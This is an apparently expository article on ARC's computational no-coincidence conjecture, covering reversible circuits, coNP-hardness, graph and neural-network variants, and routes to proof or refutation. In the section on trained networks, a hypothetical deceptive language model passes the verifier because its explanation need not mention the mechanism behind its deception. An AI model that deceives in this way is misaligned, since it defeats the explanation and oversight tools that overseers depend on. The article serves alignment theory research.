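For n = 20, a circuit has 400 layers of 20 gates each. Choosing one of 40,320 functions for each of the 8,000 gates takes about 122,000 bits, and arranging the 60 wires across all 400 layers takes about 109,000 more, for a total of about 231,000 bits. This counts some circuits more than once, so the true total is smaller.

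The actual share of circuits with property P is much larger than e^(−2ⁿ). For n = 20, e^(−2ⁿ) is about 2^−1,513,000. But there are at most 2^231,000 circuits, and the one that flips every bit has property P, so the share is at least 2^−231,000. ARC argues from this mismatch that, because chance can't be expected to produce even one circuit with property P, any circuit that has it presumably has some structure that explains why. The conjecture adds that a short π can always convey that structure to V.

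The argument is heuristic because it treats a random circuit as a random shuffle. Theorists conjecture that reversible circuits with not much more than n random layers are pseudorandom, meaning no efficient test can distinguish them from random shuffles. But no efficient test could detect an event with probability 2^−1,513,000, so pseudorandomness doesn't show that the estimate is right.

### Small circuits

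For small n, many circuits should have the property by chance. The expected number of such circuits drops below one at about n = 16, and the expected total for all n from 17 upwards is below 2^−50,000.

The lucky circuits for n = 10 don't count against the conjecture, because V can check them without advice by running each circuit on the roughly one million inputs that end in ten zeros. The same is true for larger n if the circuits have many more layers than ARC suggests. Luck can produce examples only when the circuits have nearly 2ⁿ gates, and V's time limit grows with the size of the circuit. Testing all 2²ⁿ relevant inputs then takes time roughly proportional to the cube of the circuit's size, which is polynomial.

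ARC reports that in experiments with small circuits, when its researchers picked a circuit at random from those with property P, they could immediately see why the property held. This is encouraging, but it would probably have happened even if many circuits had property P by chance, with no structure to explain it. A random three-bit gate passes a given bit through unmixed with probability 3/35. For n = 10, this has to happen in 100 layers in a row, so about one circuit in 2^354 has property P because a single bit travels through it unmixed. These circuits outnumber those that have the property by chance by more than 2^1,100 to one. A random sample would therefore almost certainly contain none of the chance cases, although there should be more than 2^18,500 of them. Shallower circuits have even more of this simple structure. The experiments show what a typical circuit with property P looks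 like, but the conjecture requires an explanation for every such circuit.

### Why ARC chose reversible circuits

ARC first tried ordinary circuits with n input bits and one output bit, where the surprising property was that the circuit always outputs 1. A trivial verifier V works for this version without using π or the circuit's internal structure. V runs the circuit on 100 fixed inputs and accepts if every output is 1. It therefore accepts every circuit with the property, while a circuit that behaves like a random function passes with probability only 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

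This version also had a problem because random ordinary circuits don't behave like random functions. An AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four inputs, so it loses information. Once two inputs to a circuit produce the same values across a whole layer, they produce the same values in every later layer. In a deep enough circuit, all the inputs usually merge this way, so most such circuits output a constant. A circuit that always outputs 1 is not an outrageous coincidence if a large share of random circuits do the same.

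ARC then considered the property of never outputting all zeros, for circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits. A random function outputs all zeros on about 2ⁿ of its 2²ⁿ inputs, or one in 2ⁿ, so a verifier that samples inputs at random would need about 2ⁿ tries to find one. This dealt with the trivial verifier, but random circuits still tended to be constant. ARC therefore switched to reversible circuits, whose gates never map two inputs to the same output, and chose property P, which is just as hard to test by sampling.

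The choice of gates also matters, because the conjecture would be trivially true for circuits made only of Toffoli gates. The Toffoli gate, the best-known reversible gate, flips its third bit if its first two bits are both 1. It leaves three zeros unchanged, so a circuit of Toffoli gates always maps the all-zeros input to the all-zeros output. No such circuit has property P, so a verifier that rejects everything meets both requirements. ARC's random circuits avoid this problem because seven in eight of the 40,320 possible gates change 000 into something else.

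ARC isn't committed to the conjecture's exact wording and would revise it if someone found another trivial verifier. It thinks any mistake in the statement is more likely to have made the conjecture trivially true than trivially false.

### Deciding property P is coNP-hard

A problem is coNP-hard if an efficient method for solving it would give an efficient method for every problem in coNP. ARC's proof that property P is this hard to decide starts from an ordinary circuit D with n input bits and one output bit. D is satisfiable if it outputs 1 on at least one input. The proof turns D into a reversible circuit C, whose input consists of three n-bit blocks x, y and z:

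- if D(x) = 1, then C(x, y, z) = (x, y, z);
- if D(x) = 0, then C(x, y, z) = (x, y, z̄), where z̄ is z with every bit flipped.

C is reversible because running it twice restores the input. If the input ends in n zeros, z is all zeros. The output then ends in n zeros if D(x) = 1 and in n ones if D(x) = 0. So C has property P exactly when D(x) = 0 for every x, that is, when D is unsatisfiable. (ARC's post gives this construction but mistakenly says that property P holds when D is satisfiable.) Deciding whether a circuit is unsatisfiable is as hard as any problem in coNP, so deciding whether C has property P is too.

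The proof also needs a way to build C from small reversible gates. Reversible circuits normally store intermediate results on spare wires that start at 0, but C has no such wires, since x, y and z can take any values. Jordan (2013), in *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete*, solved the same problem to prove that it is coNP-hard to tell whether two reversible circuits compute the same function. His method computes by permuting five wires, whatever values they hold.

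For C, a related trick can borrow wires from the y block. Suppose that the circuit should flip a bit t exactly when f and g are both 1, and that u and v are borrowed bits with unknown values. The circuit flips t if u and v are both 1, and does this four times: with u and v unchanged, with f added to u, with f added to u and g to v, and with only g added to v. (Adding f to u means flipping u if f is 1.) Modulo 2, the total is

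uv + (u + f)v + (u + f)(v + g) + u(v + g) = fg

The unknown values cancel, and u and v return to their original values. Repeating this level by level computes any formula with few levels, and deciding whether such formulas are unsatisfiable is already coNP-hard.

### Why 99% and not 100%

If V had to reject every circuit without property P, an accepted π would be a certificate that the circuit has P. Because deciding P is coNP-hard, NP would then equal coNP. Conversely, if NP = coNP, a verifier this strict exists. ARC doesn't believe that NP = coNP, so the conjecture has to be much weaker to be plausible.

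The conjecture is much weaker than one requiring V to reject every circuit without property P, as the circuits in the hardness proof show. Deciding which of these circuits have P is as hard as any problem in coNP, but V doesn't have to decide this. π can be a description of D, and V can accept after checking that the construction produces C from D, whether or not D is satisfiable. V will wrongly accept every C built from a satisfiable D, but random circuits almost never have this form, so V still rejects 99% of them.

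ARC thinks some wrong acceptances are inevitable. Its example is a circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no discernible pattern. The first n bits make no difference to whether the output ends in n zeros, which leaves 2ⁿ cases. Each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving such an output, so the chance that none does is about 1/e, or 37%. Many of these circuits therefore have property P by chance, and V has to accept them all. ARC's solution is for V to accept any circuit that leaves its first n bits alone, including the about 63% that lack the property.

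V can also accept circuits for much cruder reasons. For n = 20, a random circuit has about 1,000 gates that leave 000 unchanged, since one in eight possible gate functions does so. Random circuits almost never have more than 1,200 such gates, so V could accept every circuit that does. V needs advice only for circuits that look random on every simple check of this kind.

ARC chose 99% mainly for convenience. It suspects the conjecture would still hold if V had to reject all but an exponentially small share of random circuits. But a stricter V would have to check more thoroughly, which might require longer advice or more time. A follow-up post, *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture*, starts from a slightly weaker version in which V only has to reject 99% of random circuits without property P. It shows that this version, with an extra assumption, implies arbitrarily stronger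 ones, though one commenter saw no reason to believe the assumption. According to ARC, many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false even at 99%.

### Truths without short reasons

Some critics doubt Gowers's principle because they think most mathematical truths have no short explanation. Stephen Wolfram has argued that many simple systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to run them. If an arbitrary cellular automaton (a row or grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule) takes 15,000 bits to describe and is still running after 15,000 steps, there may be no better explanation than the run itself. Gödel's speed-up theorem seems to support this view, since it implies that in any standard formal system, some short provable statements have only extremely long proofs. Allowing heuristic arguments as well as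 proofs may not help, because any fixed system of heuristic arguments would presumably have similar limits. On this view, mathematicians believe in the principle only because they choose to study things like π that turn out to have good explanations.

Jacob Hilton of ARC agrees that plenty of facts are true for no reason, but replies that these facts aren't surprising enough to need one. Whether a fact needs a reason depends on how unlikely it is compared with the amount of selection that went into finding it. Ten bits are enough to specify any one of 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten of them will be, and those ten need no explanation. A reason is needed only if someone can use k bits to pick out something whose chance of being true was far below 2⁻ᵏ. An automaton that takes 15,000 bits to describe and is still running after 15,000 steps is far from meeting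 this condition, since many automata run for that long. A circuit with property P for n = 20 easily meets it, because the circuit takes at most 231,000 bits to describe and its chance of having the property was 2^−1,513,000.

Hilton's reply deals with most of the critics' examples, but it relies on the estimate e^(−2ⁿ), and so on the presumption of independence. It also sets no limit on how long a reason can be. The statements in Gödel's theorem have proofs, and a circuit might likewise have property P because of some structure that no π of polynomial length could describe. To refute the conjecture, though, such a circuit would also have to be one that V could not distinguish from a random circuit in any other way. A circuit that searches for a contradiction in some formal system would not refute it, because V could detect that kind of circuit and accept it without determining whether the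 system is consistent.

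## Versions of the conjecture for graphs and neural networks

Before ARC's researchers settled on circuits, they tried a version of the no-coincidence idea for graphs, which consist of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges). That version turned out to be true. Hilton described it in a comment on ARC's post about the circuit conjecture.

### Counting triangles

The graphs have three groups of n vertices, and edges run only between different groups, so there are 3n² possible edges. Each is present independently with probability p, which is about 1/√n. A triangle consists of one vertex from each group, with an edge between each pair. For n = 10,000, p is 1%, and a typical graph has about 3 million edges and 1 million triangles, give or take 2,000.

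The average number of triangles grows like n^1.5 and the standard deviation like n^0.75. Hilton counts it as an outrageous coincidence if a graph has at least about n^(1.75+ε) triangles, for some fixed ε above zero, or roughly n^(1+ε) standard deviations above the average. If triangle counts followed a bell curve, you wouldn't expect any of the 2^(3n²) possible graphs to have an excess this large by chance when n is large. ARC later applied the same standard to property P.

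The proposition is that for every ε above zero there is a linear-time verifier V, which reads the list of edges and an advice string π, such that:

- for every large enough graph with at least about n^(1.75+ε) triangles, there is a π of length linear in the number of edges that makes V accept;
- for a random graph, the probability that any π makes V accept tends to zero as n grows.

Linear time means that V takes a number of steps at most proportional to the length of its input. If V could take any polynomial time, the proposition would be trivial, because V could ignore π and count the triangles. A simple way to count them is to take each edge between the first two groups and go through one endpoint's neighbours in the third. For n = 10,000, this takes about 100 million steps, while the list has only 3 million edges, and the gap widens as n grows.

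Hilton left the proof as an exercise. In one solution, V first counts each vertex's neighbours in each of the other groups, and accepts immediately if any count is more than twice the expected number. For n = 10,000, the expected number in a random graph is about 100, and almost certainly no vertex has more than 200 neighbours in any other group.

Otherwise, π must describe a subtler irregularity. It assigns each vertex in the first two groups a weight, possibly negative, so that the squares of the weights in each group add up to 1. For every edge between these groups, V multiplies the weights at the two ends. It then adds up the products and subtracts the total expected from random edges. In a random graph, no choice of weights gives a result much above 2n^0.25, which is 20 for n = 10,000. But a standard matrix inequality implies that if a graph passes the neighbour-count check and still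 has n^(1.75+ε) triangles, some choice of weights gives at least about n^(0.25+ε)/2. For large n this is far above the random level, so V can set a threshold between the two.

For example, suppose each group of 10,000 vertices is divided into 100 clusters of 100, each cluster is matched with one cluster in each of the other two groups, and every vertex is joined to all the vertices in its matching clusters. Every vertex then has exactly 100 neighbours in each of the other groups, so the neighbour count looks normal, but the graph has 100 million triangles instead of 1 million. π can give a weight of 1/10 to every vertex in one cluster of the first group and in the matching cluster of the second, and 0 to the rest. The 10,000 edges between these clusters contribute 1/100 each, for a total of 100. Random edges would give 1 on average, and subtracting this leaves 99.

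Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to polygons with more sides, using k groups of vertices in a cycle, and to permanents. Hilton's hint for polygons is to write the number of polygons as the trace of a product of matrices, one for each pair of neighbouring groups. Although permanents are #P-hard to compute, ARC concluded that none of these settings was rich enough to make the principle interesting. In the triangle proof, for instance, two simple kinds of irregularity account for every large excess. A standard algorithm can also find good weights quickly, so V hardly needs the advice.

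Circuits are much more varied. The Alignment Research Center points out that many mathematical propositions can be written as statements about circuits, including Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A verifier for circuits might therefore have to recognise very different kinds of reasons.

### When random neural networks behave like random functions

ARC is mainly interested in neural networks, and a version of the conjecture for them needs a property that random networks almost never have. The rarity of a property is easiest to estimate when a random network's outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) works out when this happens.

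Dunbar and Aaronson consider networks with n neurons in every layer. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, with random weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0, and applies a fixed activation function σ to the sum. Common choices for σ are ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, and tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The network's outputs are the sums in the last layer, before σ. Dunbar and Aaronson scale the inputs and weights so that every sum has variance 1.

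Take two inputs, and let k be the correlation between a neuron's sums on them, across all the random choices of weights. If the inputs are strings of 1s and −1s that agree in three quarters of their positions, k starts at 0.5. In a very wide network, the correlation in the next layer depends only on k:

C(k) = E[σ(z₁)σ(z₂)] / E[σ(z)²]

Here z follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and z₁ and z₂ are two such variables with correlation k. Dunbar and Aaronson show that C can be expanded as

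C(k) = c₀ + c₁k + c₂k² + c₃k³ + …

where none of the coefficients is negative and they add up to 1. The constant term c₀ is the square of the average of σ(z), divided by the average of σ(z)².

If σ has zero mean, c₀ is 0. Unless σ is purely linear, C(k) is then closer to 0 than k is for any nonzero k between −1 and 1, because the higher powers of k are smaller in size than k. The correlation therefore shrinks from layer to layer towards 0, which is a fixed point of C (a value that C leaves unchanged). If σ is purely linear, C(k) = k and the correlation never changes. If σ has a nonzero mean, C(0) is above 0, so even uncorrelated inputs become correlated, and the correlation settles at a fixed point above 0.

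The table applies C repeatedly to two inputs whose correlation starts at 0.5.

| Activation function | Mean of σ(z) | C(0) | Correlation after 1, 2 and 3 layers | Eventual correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.399 | 0.318 | 0.61, 0.68, 0.74 | 1 |
| tanh | 0 | 0 | 0.47, 0.45, 0.42 | 0 |
| ReLU minus 0.399 | 0 | 0 | 0.43, 0.36, 0.29 | 0 |

The value 1 is a fixed point for every σ, because identical inputs always give identical outputs. With ReLU, the values for other pairs of inputs drift towards 1, while with tanh or shifted ReLU they move away from it. For tanh, −1 is also a fixed point, so an input and its negative always give opposite outputs.

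Dunbar and Aaronson prove that the correlation between any two inputs falls exponentially with depth exactly when σ is nonlinear and has zero mean, provided that neither input is a multiple of the other. ReLU and its smoother relative GeLU don't have zero mean, but subtracting a constant from each fixes this. Without the shift, a deep ReLU network gives nearly the same output on all inputs of the same length. ARC had a similar problem with ordinary circuits, most of which output a constant when deep enough.

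### A conjecture about tanh networks

Dunbar and Aaronson then propose a version of ARC's conjecture for random tanh neural networks with n inputs, n outputs, n neurons per layer and depth proportional to log n. The surprising property is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made up of 1s and −1s gives an output whose n numbers are all negative. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V such that every network with this property has a π of polynomial length that V accepts, while for 99% of random networks V accepts no π. They take no position on whether this is true, but offer it as the "correct" counterpart of ARC's conjecture for neural networks.

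The conjecture as written is probably false, because the property isn't rare. On any one input, each of the n outputs is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the outputs are independent once the previous layer's values are fixed. The chance that all n are negative is 2⁻ⁿ, so among the 2ⁿ inputs, the expected number that give an all-negative output is one. If different inputs behave almost independently, about 1/e of networks (37%) have no such input and therefore have the property. V would have to accept all of these, so it couldn't reject 99% of random networks.

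The conjecture could avoid this problem only if random networks matched inputs to patterns of positive and negative outputs almost one to one. By symmetry, the all-negative pattern is as likely to be missing as any other, so fewer than 1% of the 2ⁿ patterns could be missing on average. A random function would miss 37% of them, and there is no evident reason for a random network to miss so many fewer.

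In ARC's conjecture, by contrast, about 2ⁿ inputs should break property P, so the chance that none does is tiny. Hilton has said that if property P turned out not to be rare, ARC would probably have to abandon its conjecture. The tanh version looks easier to repair, for example by changing the property to require that the first n/2 outputs are never all negative. About 2^(n/2) inputs should then break it, and if different inputs behave independently, the chance that none does is about e^(−2^(n/2)).

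Dunbar and Aaronson's theorem establishes that kind of independence only for a fixed set of inputs as the network grows, not for all 2ⁿ inputs together. It also excludes pairs such as x and −x, which the conjecture includes, and relies on an approximation that ignores some small effects of finite width. The remaining dependence between outputs shrinks only polynomially in n, whereas for random reversible circuits of polynomial size it is exponentially small. Dunbar and Aaronson warn that making it exponentially small in a neural network may require exponential width. The conjecture involves probabilities as small as 2⁻ⁿ, and an error of 1/n would be much larger than these.

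### Low loss as the surprising property

A random network does nothing useful, whereas the Alignment Research Center (ARC) most wants to explain a language model's success at predicting text. A commenter on ARC's post sketched a version of the conjecture for this case. It starts with a computable process that generates random text regular enough that a good model could predict it much better than by giving every word equal probability. The surprising property is that a transformer T has low average loss on this text, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability T gave to the actual next word. If T gives equal probability to each of 50,000 words, for example, its loss is ln 50,000, or about 10.8.

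The commenter conjectured that there is a deterministic polynomial-time verifier V that accepts every transformer T with low average loss, given a suitable π of polynomial length, and that accepts no π for 99% of transformers. The commenter added that V can't ignore π and just test T on a few texts, because the property concerns an average. Such testing worked for circuits that always output 1 because they pass every test, but a transformer with low average loss can still predict a few texts badly. If V always used the same 100 texts, a transformer could predict those badly and nearly everything else well. It would fail the test even though the conjecture requires V to accept it.

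This difficulty goes away if π specifies the 100 texts. Some batch of texts must have a loss no higher than T's average, so every transformer with low average loss has a π that works. Random transformers would still fail, because with the usual starting weights they assign nearly equal probability to every token, and their loss is near 10.8 on any text that π might specify. But V would then meet both requirements without examining T's weights, and π would explain nothing. The sketch therefore seems trivially true, much like ARC's first attempt with ordinary circuits, and would need a stricter statement to be interesting.

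The four versions compare as follows.

| Object | Surprising property | Status | Distance from a trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random three-part graph | At least about n^(1.75+ε) triangles | Proved | A graph doesn't compute anything |
| Random reversible circuit | Property P | Open | It computes, but with random gates and no training |
| Wide random tanh network | No all-negative output on inputs of 1s and −1s | Probably false as written, but repairable | It has a neural network's structure, but random weights |
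| Transformer | Low average loss on generated text | Rough sketch, probably true for a trivial reason | Trained language models have this property, but V only has to reject random ones |

### Trained networks and the 99% requirement

Even a proof of a well-stated version for transformers would reveal little about what explanation V accepts for a particular trained model. Soundness concerns random networks, and trained networks are very different. Just as V can accept a circuit because it has too many gates of one kind, it could accept a trained network because of some crude statistical difference between its weights and random ones.

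Raising the 99% wouldn't solve this problem by itself. There are 2^(16 billion) possible networks with a billion 16-bit weights. Even if V rejected all but one in 2^(1 million) of them, it could still accept 2^(15.999 billion), more than enough to include every network of this size that anyone will ever train.

Suppose two such models have the same low loss, but one is honest and the other is deceptive. Completeness guarantees that each has a π that V accepts. The conjecture doesn't require the deceptive model's π to mention the mechanism behind its deception, because a description of how the model predicts ordinary text may be enough for V to accept π.

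ARC wants explanations that cover a network's whole mechanism, and Neyman's best guess is that these explanations would model the distribution of the network's internal activity. Such a model would include facts the network learned from its training data, for example that "Barack" is usually followed by "Obama". He added that ARC hadn't fully worked this out. The commenter who raised the question suspected that most of a language model's low loss comes from such knowledge. An explanation might then be mostly a compressed lookup table, and the commenter doubted that this would rule out dangerous interactions between the parts.

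## What refuting or proving the conjecture would take

The conjecture about reversible circuits is the most carefully stated of these versions. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a proof or a refutation, but one could have gone unnoticed. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson notes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic now upload AI-written mathematics without announcing it.

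### A refutation would settle P versus NP

The conjecture is true if NP = coNP and at most 1% of random circuits have property P. If NP = coNP, every circuit with property P has a short certificate, so some verifier accepts exactly these circuits and rejects at least 99% of random circuits.

Refuting the conjecture therefore requires proving either that NP ≠ coNP or that property P isn't rare. Proving NP ≠ coNP would also settle the P versus NP problem (this P is unrelated to property P). If P equaled NP, every problem in NP would have an efficient algorithm, and swapping the algorithm's yes and no answers would solve the complementary problem in coNP, so NP and coNP would be the same.

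Property P is very likely rare. The gates in the last layer are random, so each input is equally likely to give any of the 2³ⁿ outputs, and the expected number of inputs that break property P is exactly 2ⁿ. Many circuits could still have no such inputs if the outputs for different inputs were strongly correlated. But when two inputs to a gate differ, its outputs differ in 12/7 bits on average, so a one-bit difference soon spreads to about half the wires in ARC's circuits, which have n² layers. If the outputs for each pair of inputs are as close to independent as this suggests, Chebyshev's inequality limits the share of circuits with property P to about 2⁻ⁿ, or one in a million for n = 20.

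P versus NP is still open. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow writes that nobody has a good approach to it and that he doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by a person or a machine. A proof that P ≠ NP would have to show that every efficient algorithm, including every neural network with any weights, fails on some problem in NP.

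In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released separate AI-generated proofs that VP ≠ VNP, settling a relative of P versus NP for algebraic circuits, which add and multiply numbers. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that algebraic circuits for the permanent of an n × n matrix must grow faster than every polynomial in n. Fortnow explains there that this doesn't settle P versus NP, because algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary ones and questions about them can be much easier. For example, random testing quickly reveals whether an algebraic circuit computes anything other than zero, but deciding whether an ordinary circuit ever outputs 1 is as hard as any problem in NP, even if the circuit has only two layers.

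Aaronson expects a proof that P ≠ NP before long. He was especially impressed by an OpenAI proof that multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^2.25 steps, because he had never expected a limit of this kind to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. But even a proof that NP ≠ coNP wouldn't refute ARC's conjecture, because it would show that no verifier can recognise property P without error, and V is allowed to make mistakes.

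### Counterexamples that supply their own advice

A counterexample to the conjecture would have to include infinitely many circuits, because V could store a finite list of exceptions. The obvious candidate is a family of ever larger circuits with property P for which no verifier has suitable advice of polynomial length. But as a commenter on ARC's post pointed out, showing that the family is a counterexample requires a proof that all its members have property P. That proof stays the same length however large the circuits become, so it can serve as the advice for all of them.

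For example, let D be a circuit that computes a × b and b × a and outputs 1 if they differ. D is unsatisfiable for numbers of any length, so ARC's construction always turns it into a reversible circuit with property P. The advice can consist of the length of the numbers, a program that generates the reversible circuit for each length, and a proof that every circuit the program generates has property P. V checks the proof, runs the program to confirm that it outputs the circuit in question, and accepts if both checks succeed. Any verifier can include this procedure without becoming less sound, because the procedure never accepts a circuit that lacks property P, assuming the proof's axioms are true.

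Neyman replied that the argument rules out only constructive refutations. Someone might prove that every verifier misses some circuit with property P without identifying the circuit. Mathematicians often prove that something exists without finding an example. For instance, most functions from n bits to one bit need enormous circuits because there are far fewer small circuits than functions, but the proof doesn't identify any particular function that needs one.

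A simple counting argument can't refute the conjecture. V may accept up to 1% of all circuits, far more than have property P, so it could accept every circuit with P without exceeding 1%. A refutation would have to use the limits on V's running time and on the length of π.

### A verifier that accepts anything compressible

Another verifier, which ignores property P, limits refutations further. Let L be the number of bits needed to record all the random choices behind a circuit (about 231,000 for n = 20). The advice π is a program, and V accepts if π is at most L − 10 bits long and prints the circuit within a fixed polynomial time limit, such as L³ steps.

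There are fewer than 2^(L−9) programs of at most L − 10 bits, and each prints at most one circuit. The random choices have 2^L equally likely outcomes. V therefore accepts fewer than 1 in 2⁹ = 512 random circuits, well within the 1% that the conjecture allows.

V does accept every large circuit that a fast enough program can generate from a short seed. Suppose all the circuits in some family have property P, and a program generates each one from a seed half as long as the circuit's description. Once the circuits are large enough, the program and the seed together are more than ten bits shorter than L, so they can serve as π. A slower program needs a verifier with a higher time limit. Unlike the commenter's argument, this one works even if nobody can prove that the family has property P.

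If the generating program instead uses a random seed longer than the circuit, a verifier designed for this one family can take the whole seed as π and run the program on it. Every circuit the verifier accepts has property P, so it accepts very few random circuits.

No single family of circuits that a polynomial-time program can generate from a seed will refute the conjecture, however random the circuits look, because π can contain the seed. Ordinary pseudorandomness isn't enough, since it means only that no efficient algorithm can tell the circuits from random ones without the seed. The same applies to obfuscated circuits, where the seed is the original program plus the obfuscator's random choices.

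A refutation could still use different circuits against each verifier. Every verifier has a time limit, so it might fail on a family of circuits that takes longer than that to generate. With unlimited time, a short program can generate any large circuit with property P by testing every circuit of that size on every relevant input and printing, say, the 5,000th that has the property. If at most one circuit in 2ⁿ has the property, giving a circuit's position among those that have it takes at least n fewer bits than describing the circuit directly. But the program takes exponential time. The conjecture can be false only if, for every polynomial time limit, some circuits with property P have no short program that runs within that limit.

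A string's time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it within a given time. The conjecture is true if, under some polynomial time limit, this complexity is at least ten bits below L for every large circuit with property P. The converse doesn't follow. The compression verifier doesn't accept a circuit with no short, fast program, but another verifier might accept it for a different reason.

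### Assumptions that might imply the conjecture is false

An unconditional refutation would settle P versus NP, so a more realistic goal is to refute the conjecture under some other assumption that theorists already believe. A natural candidate concerns random logical formulas. A formula made of many random conditions, with three variables in each condition and ten conditions per variable, is almost certainly unsatisfiable. The candidate assumption is that no efficient verifier, even with advice, accepts most of these formulas without also accepting some satisfiable ones.

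This assumption implies NP ≠ coNP, but it doesn't seem to refute ARC's conjecture. V can accept every circuit that ARC's construction makes from a formula, whether or not the formula is satisfiable. The assumption is about verifiers that succeed on most objects and never make a mistake, whereas ARC's V must succeed on every circuit with property P and may make mistakes on structured ones.

Proof-complexity generators have the same limitation. Such a generator is a function that stretches short strings into longer ones, so most of the longer strings are not outputs. The assumption is that, in any proof system, at most a few of these strings have short proofs that they are not outputs. This also implies NP ≠ coNP, but V can again accept all the circuits that encode statements of the form "this string is not an output", whether true or false.

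A generator whose circuits look random even to verifiers with advice would not help refute the conjecture, because nearly all of its circuits would lack property P. A verifier can confirm that a circuit lacks P if its advice is an input that breaks the property. Nearly all random circuits pass this test, so nearly all of the generator's circuits would have to pass it too.

A conditional refutation needs to connect a hard problem to random circuits. Suppose a randomised procedure could turn any ordinary circuit D into a reversible one, with two guarantees. If D is unsatisfiable, the result always has property P, and if D is satisfiable, V rejects the result about as often as it rejects random circuits. Someone with unlimited computing power could then use V to convince a sceptic that D is unsatisfiable. The sceptic would run the procedure several times and ask for advice that makes V accept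 each result. Advice for every result always exists if D is unsatisfiable, but almost never if D is satisfiable. Most theorists believe that short exchanges like this can't work for every unsatisfiable circuit, a somewhat stronger belief than NP ≠ coNP. If they are right and the procedure exists, the conjecture is false.

The same belief implies that the procedure can't give a truly random circuit for every satisfiable D. If it did, the sceptic wouldn't need V. The sceptic could secretly toss a coin to decide whether to send the procedure's result or a random circuit, then ask which it was. Testing for property P would almost always give the answer if D were unsatisfiable, but anyone could only guess if D were satisfiable, because the two would be indistinguishable. For at least some satisfiable D, the results would therefore have to differ from random circuits in a way that V can't detect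 even with advice. It isn't clear how to design such a procedure.

### De Bona's amplification

In *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* (March 2025), Glauber De Bona explores what else might follow if the conjecture is true. He describes a way to turn a verifier that makes some mistakes into one that makes fewer.

A mistake here is a circuit that lacks property P but that V accepts with some advice. The advice and an input that breaks property P together certify the mistake, so recognising mistakes is a problem in NP. Every problem in NP reduces to deciding whether a circuit lacks property P, so some efficient procedure f turns any circuit C into a circuit f(C) that lacks property P exactly when C is a mistake.

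De Bona's new verifier accepts C only if V accepts both C and f(C). If C has property P, it isn't a mistake, so f(C) also has P and V accepts both. If C is a mistake, f(C) lacks P, so V may reject f(C), in which case the new verifier corrects the mistake.

V is not guaranteed to reject f(C), so De Bona needs an extra premise, which he calls Reduction-Regularity. Roughly, he assumes that some choice of f corrects at least a fixed share δ of the mistakes, and that this holds each time someone repeats the step with the improved verifier. If δ is 10%, 88 rounds reduce the share of mistakes from 1% to less than one in a million.

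The drawback is a longer running time, because f(C) is usually longer than C. If f squares the length, the exponent in the verifier's running time may double in every round. After 88 rounds, the exponent could be 3 × 10²⁶ times as large, although the running time would still be polynomial. In De Bona's analysis, the running time can grow exponentially as the permitted share of mistakes shrinks.

De Bona considers the premise quite reasonable. He suggests that if f converts C into another kind of problem and then back into a circuit, this will probably destroy whatever structure misled V. He leans towards thinking the conjecture is false but notes that this should be hard to prove, because a refutation would imply P ≠ NP. Hilton replied that the stronger version, which involves exponential resources, still seemed plausible to him, so a proof without the extra premise would not have made him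 much less confident in the conjecture. He saw no reason why the premise should be true.

A stronger premise would give a conditional refutation. De Bona considered whether the original V, not just the latest verifier, might reject f(C) for a fixed share of the remaining mistakes in every round. If the procedures also stay equally fast, the running time grows only in proportion to the number of rounds. Another ARC researcher pointed out that this would eliminate all mistakes. There are at most 2^L circuits, so none of the mistakes are left once their share falls below 2^−L, which takes a number of rounds roughly proportional to L. The conjecture would then imply NP = coNP, so if the premise holds and NP ≠ coNP, the conjecture is false. The researcher doubted that any fairly easy argument could show this. De Bona called the assumption that the procedures stay equally fast quite optimistic.

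The compression verifier gives a further reason to doubt both premises. Suppose that V also accepts every circuit that a short, fast program can print, which barely weakens its soundness. The code of f together with C is a program that prints f(C). If f is a standard reduction, this program is short compared with f(C), because standard reductions make circuits much longer, and it runs quickly compared with the length of f(C). V would then accept f(C) even when C is a mistake, and the new verifier would correct nothing. To avoid this, f would have to produce circuits hardly longer than C or take longer than V's time limit allows.

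### Proving the conjecture

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks that the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of ZFC, meaning that nobody could prove or refute it from the standard axioms of mathematics. A proof would have to rule out every circuit that has property P by chance. The heuristic estimate implies that such circuits are extremely unlikely for large n, but doesn't prove that none exist. ARC's view also depends on its belief that NP ≠ coNP. If someone proved that NP = coNP and that property P is rare, the conjecture would follow.

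Completeness is the main difficulty. Soundness can have a very short proof, since proving it for the compression verifier only requires counting the possible programs. Nobody has a comparable argument that a verifier accepts every circuit with property P.

ARC still considers it realistic to find a particular verifier V that probably works, even if nobody can ever prove it. Once someone fixes V's time limit, the maximum length of π and the smallest n it has to handle, a finite calculation can expose any failure. A failure would be either a circuit with property P that V rejects with every permitted π, or a value of n for which V accepts too many random circuits. The calculation might take longer than the age of the universe, but written out it would be a proof in ZFC that V fails, so if no such proof exists, V works. If the claim that V works were independent of ZFC, it would therefore be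 true, and the same holds for Goldbach's conjecture. This reasoning doesn't apply to ARC's full conjecture, because showing that one verifier fails doesn't rule out the others.

People could also test such a verifier in practice. For n = 20, checking whether a circuit has property P takes at most 2⁴⁰ runs, or about a trillion, which is feasible for a small circuit. Researchers could look for circuits that pass this check but don't fit any pattern that V accepts. Repeated failure to find one would be evidence for V. A circuit for which nobody could find π would be weak evidence against V, because a suitable π might exist but be hard to find.

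### What each outcome would show

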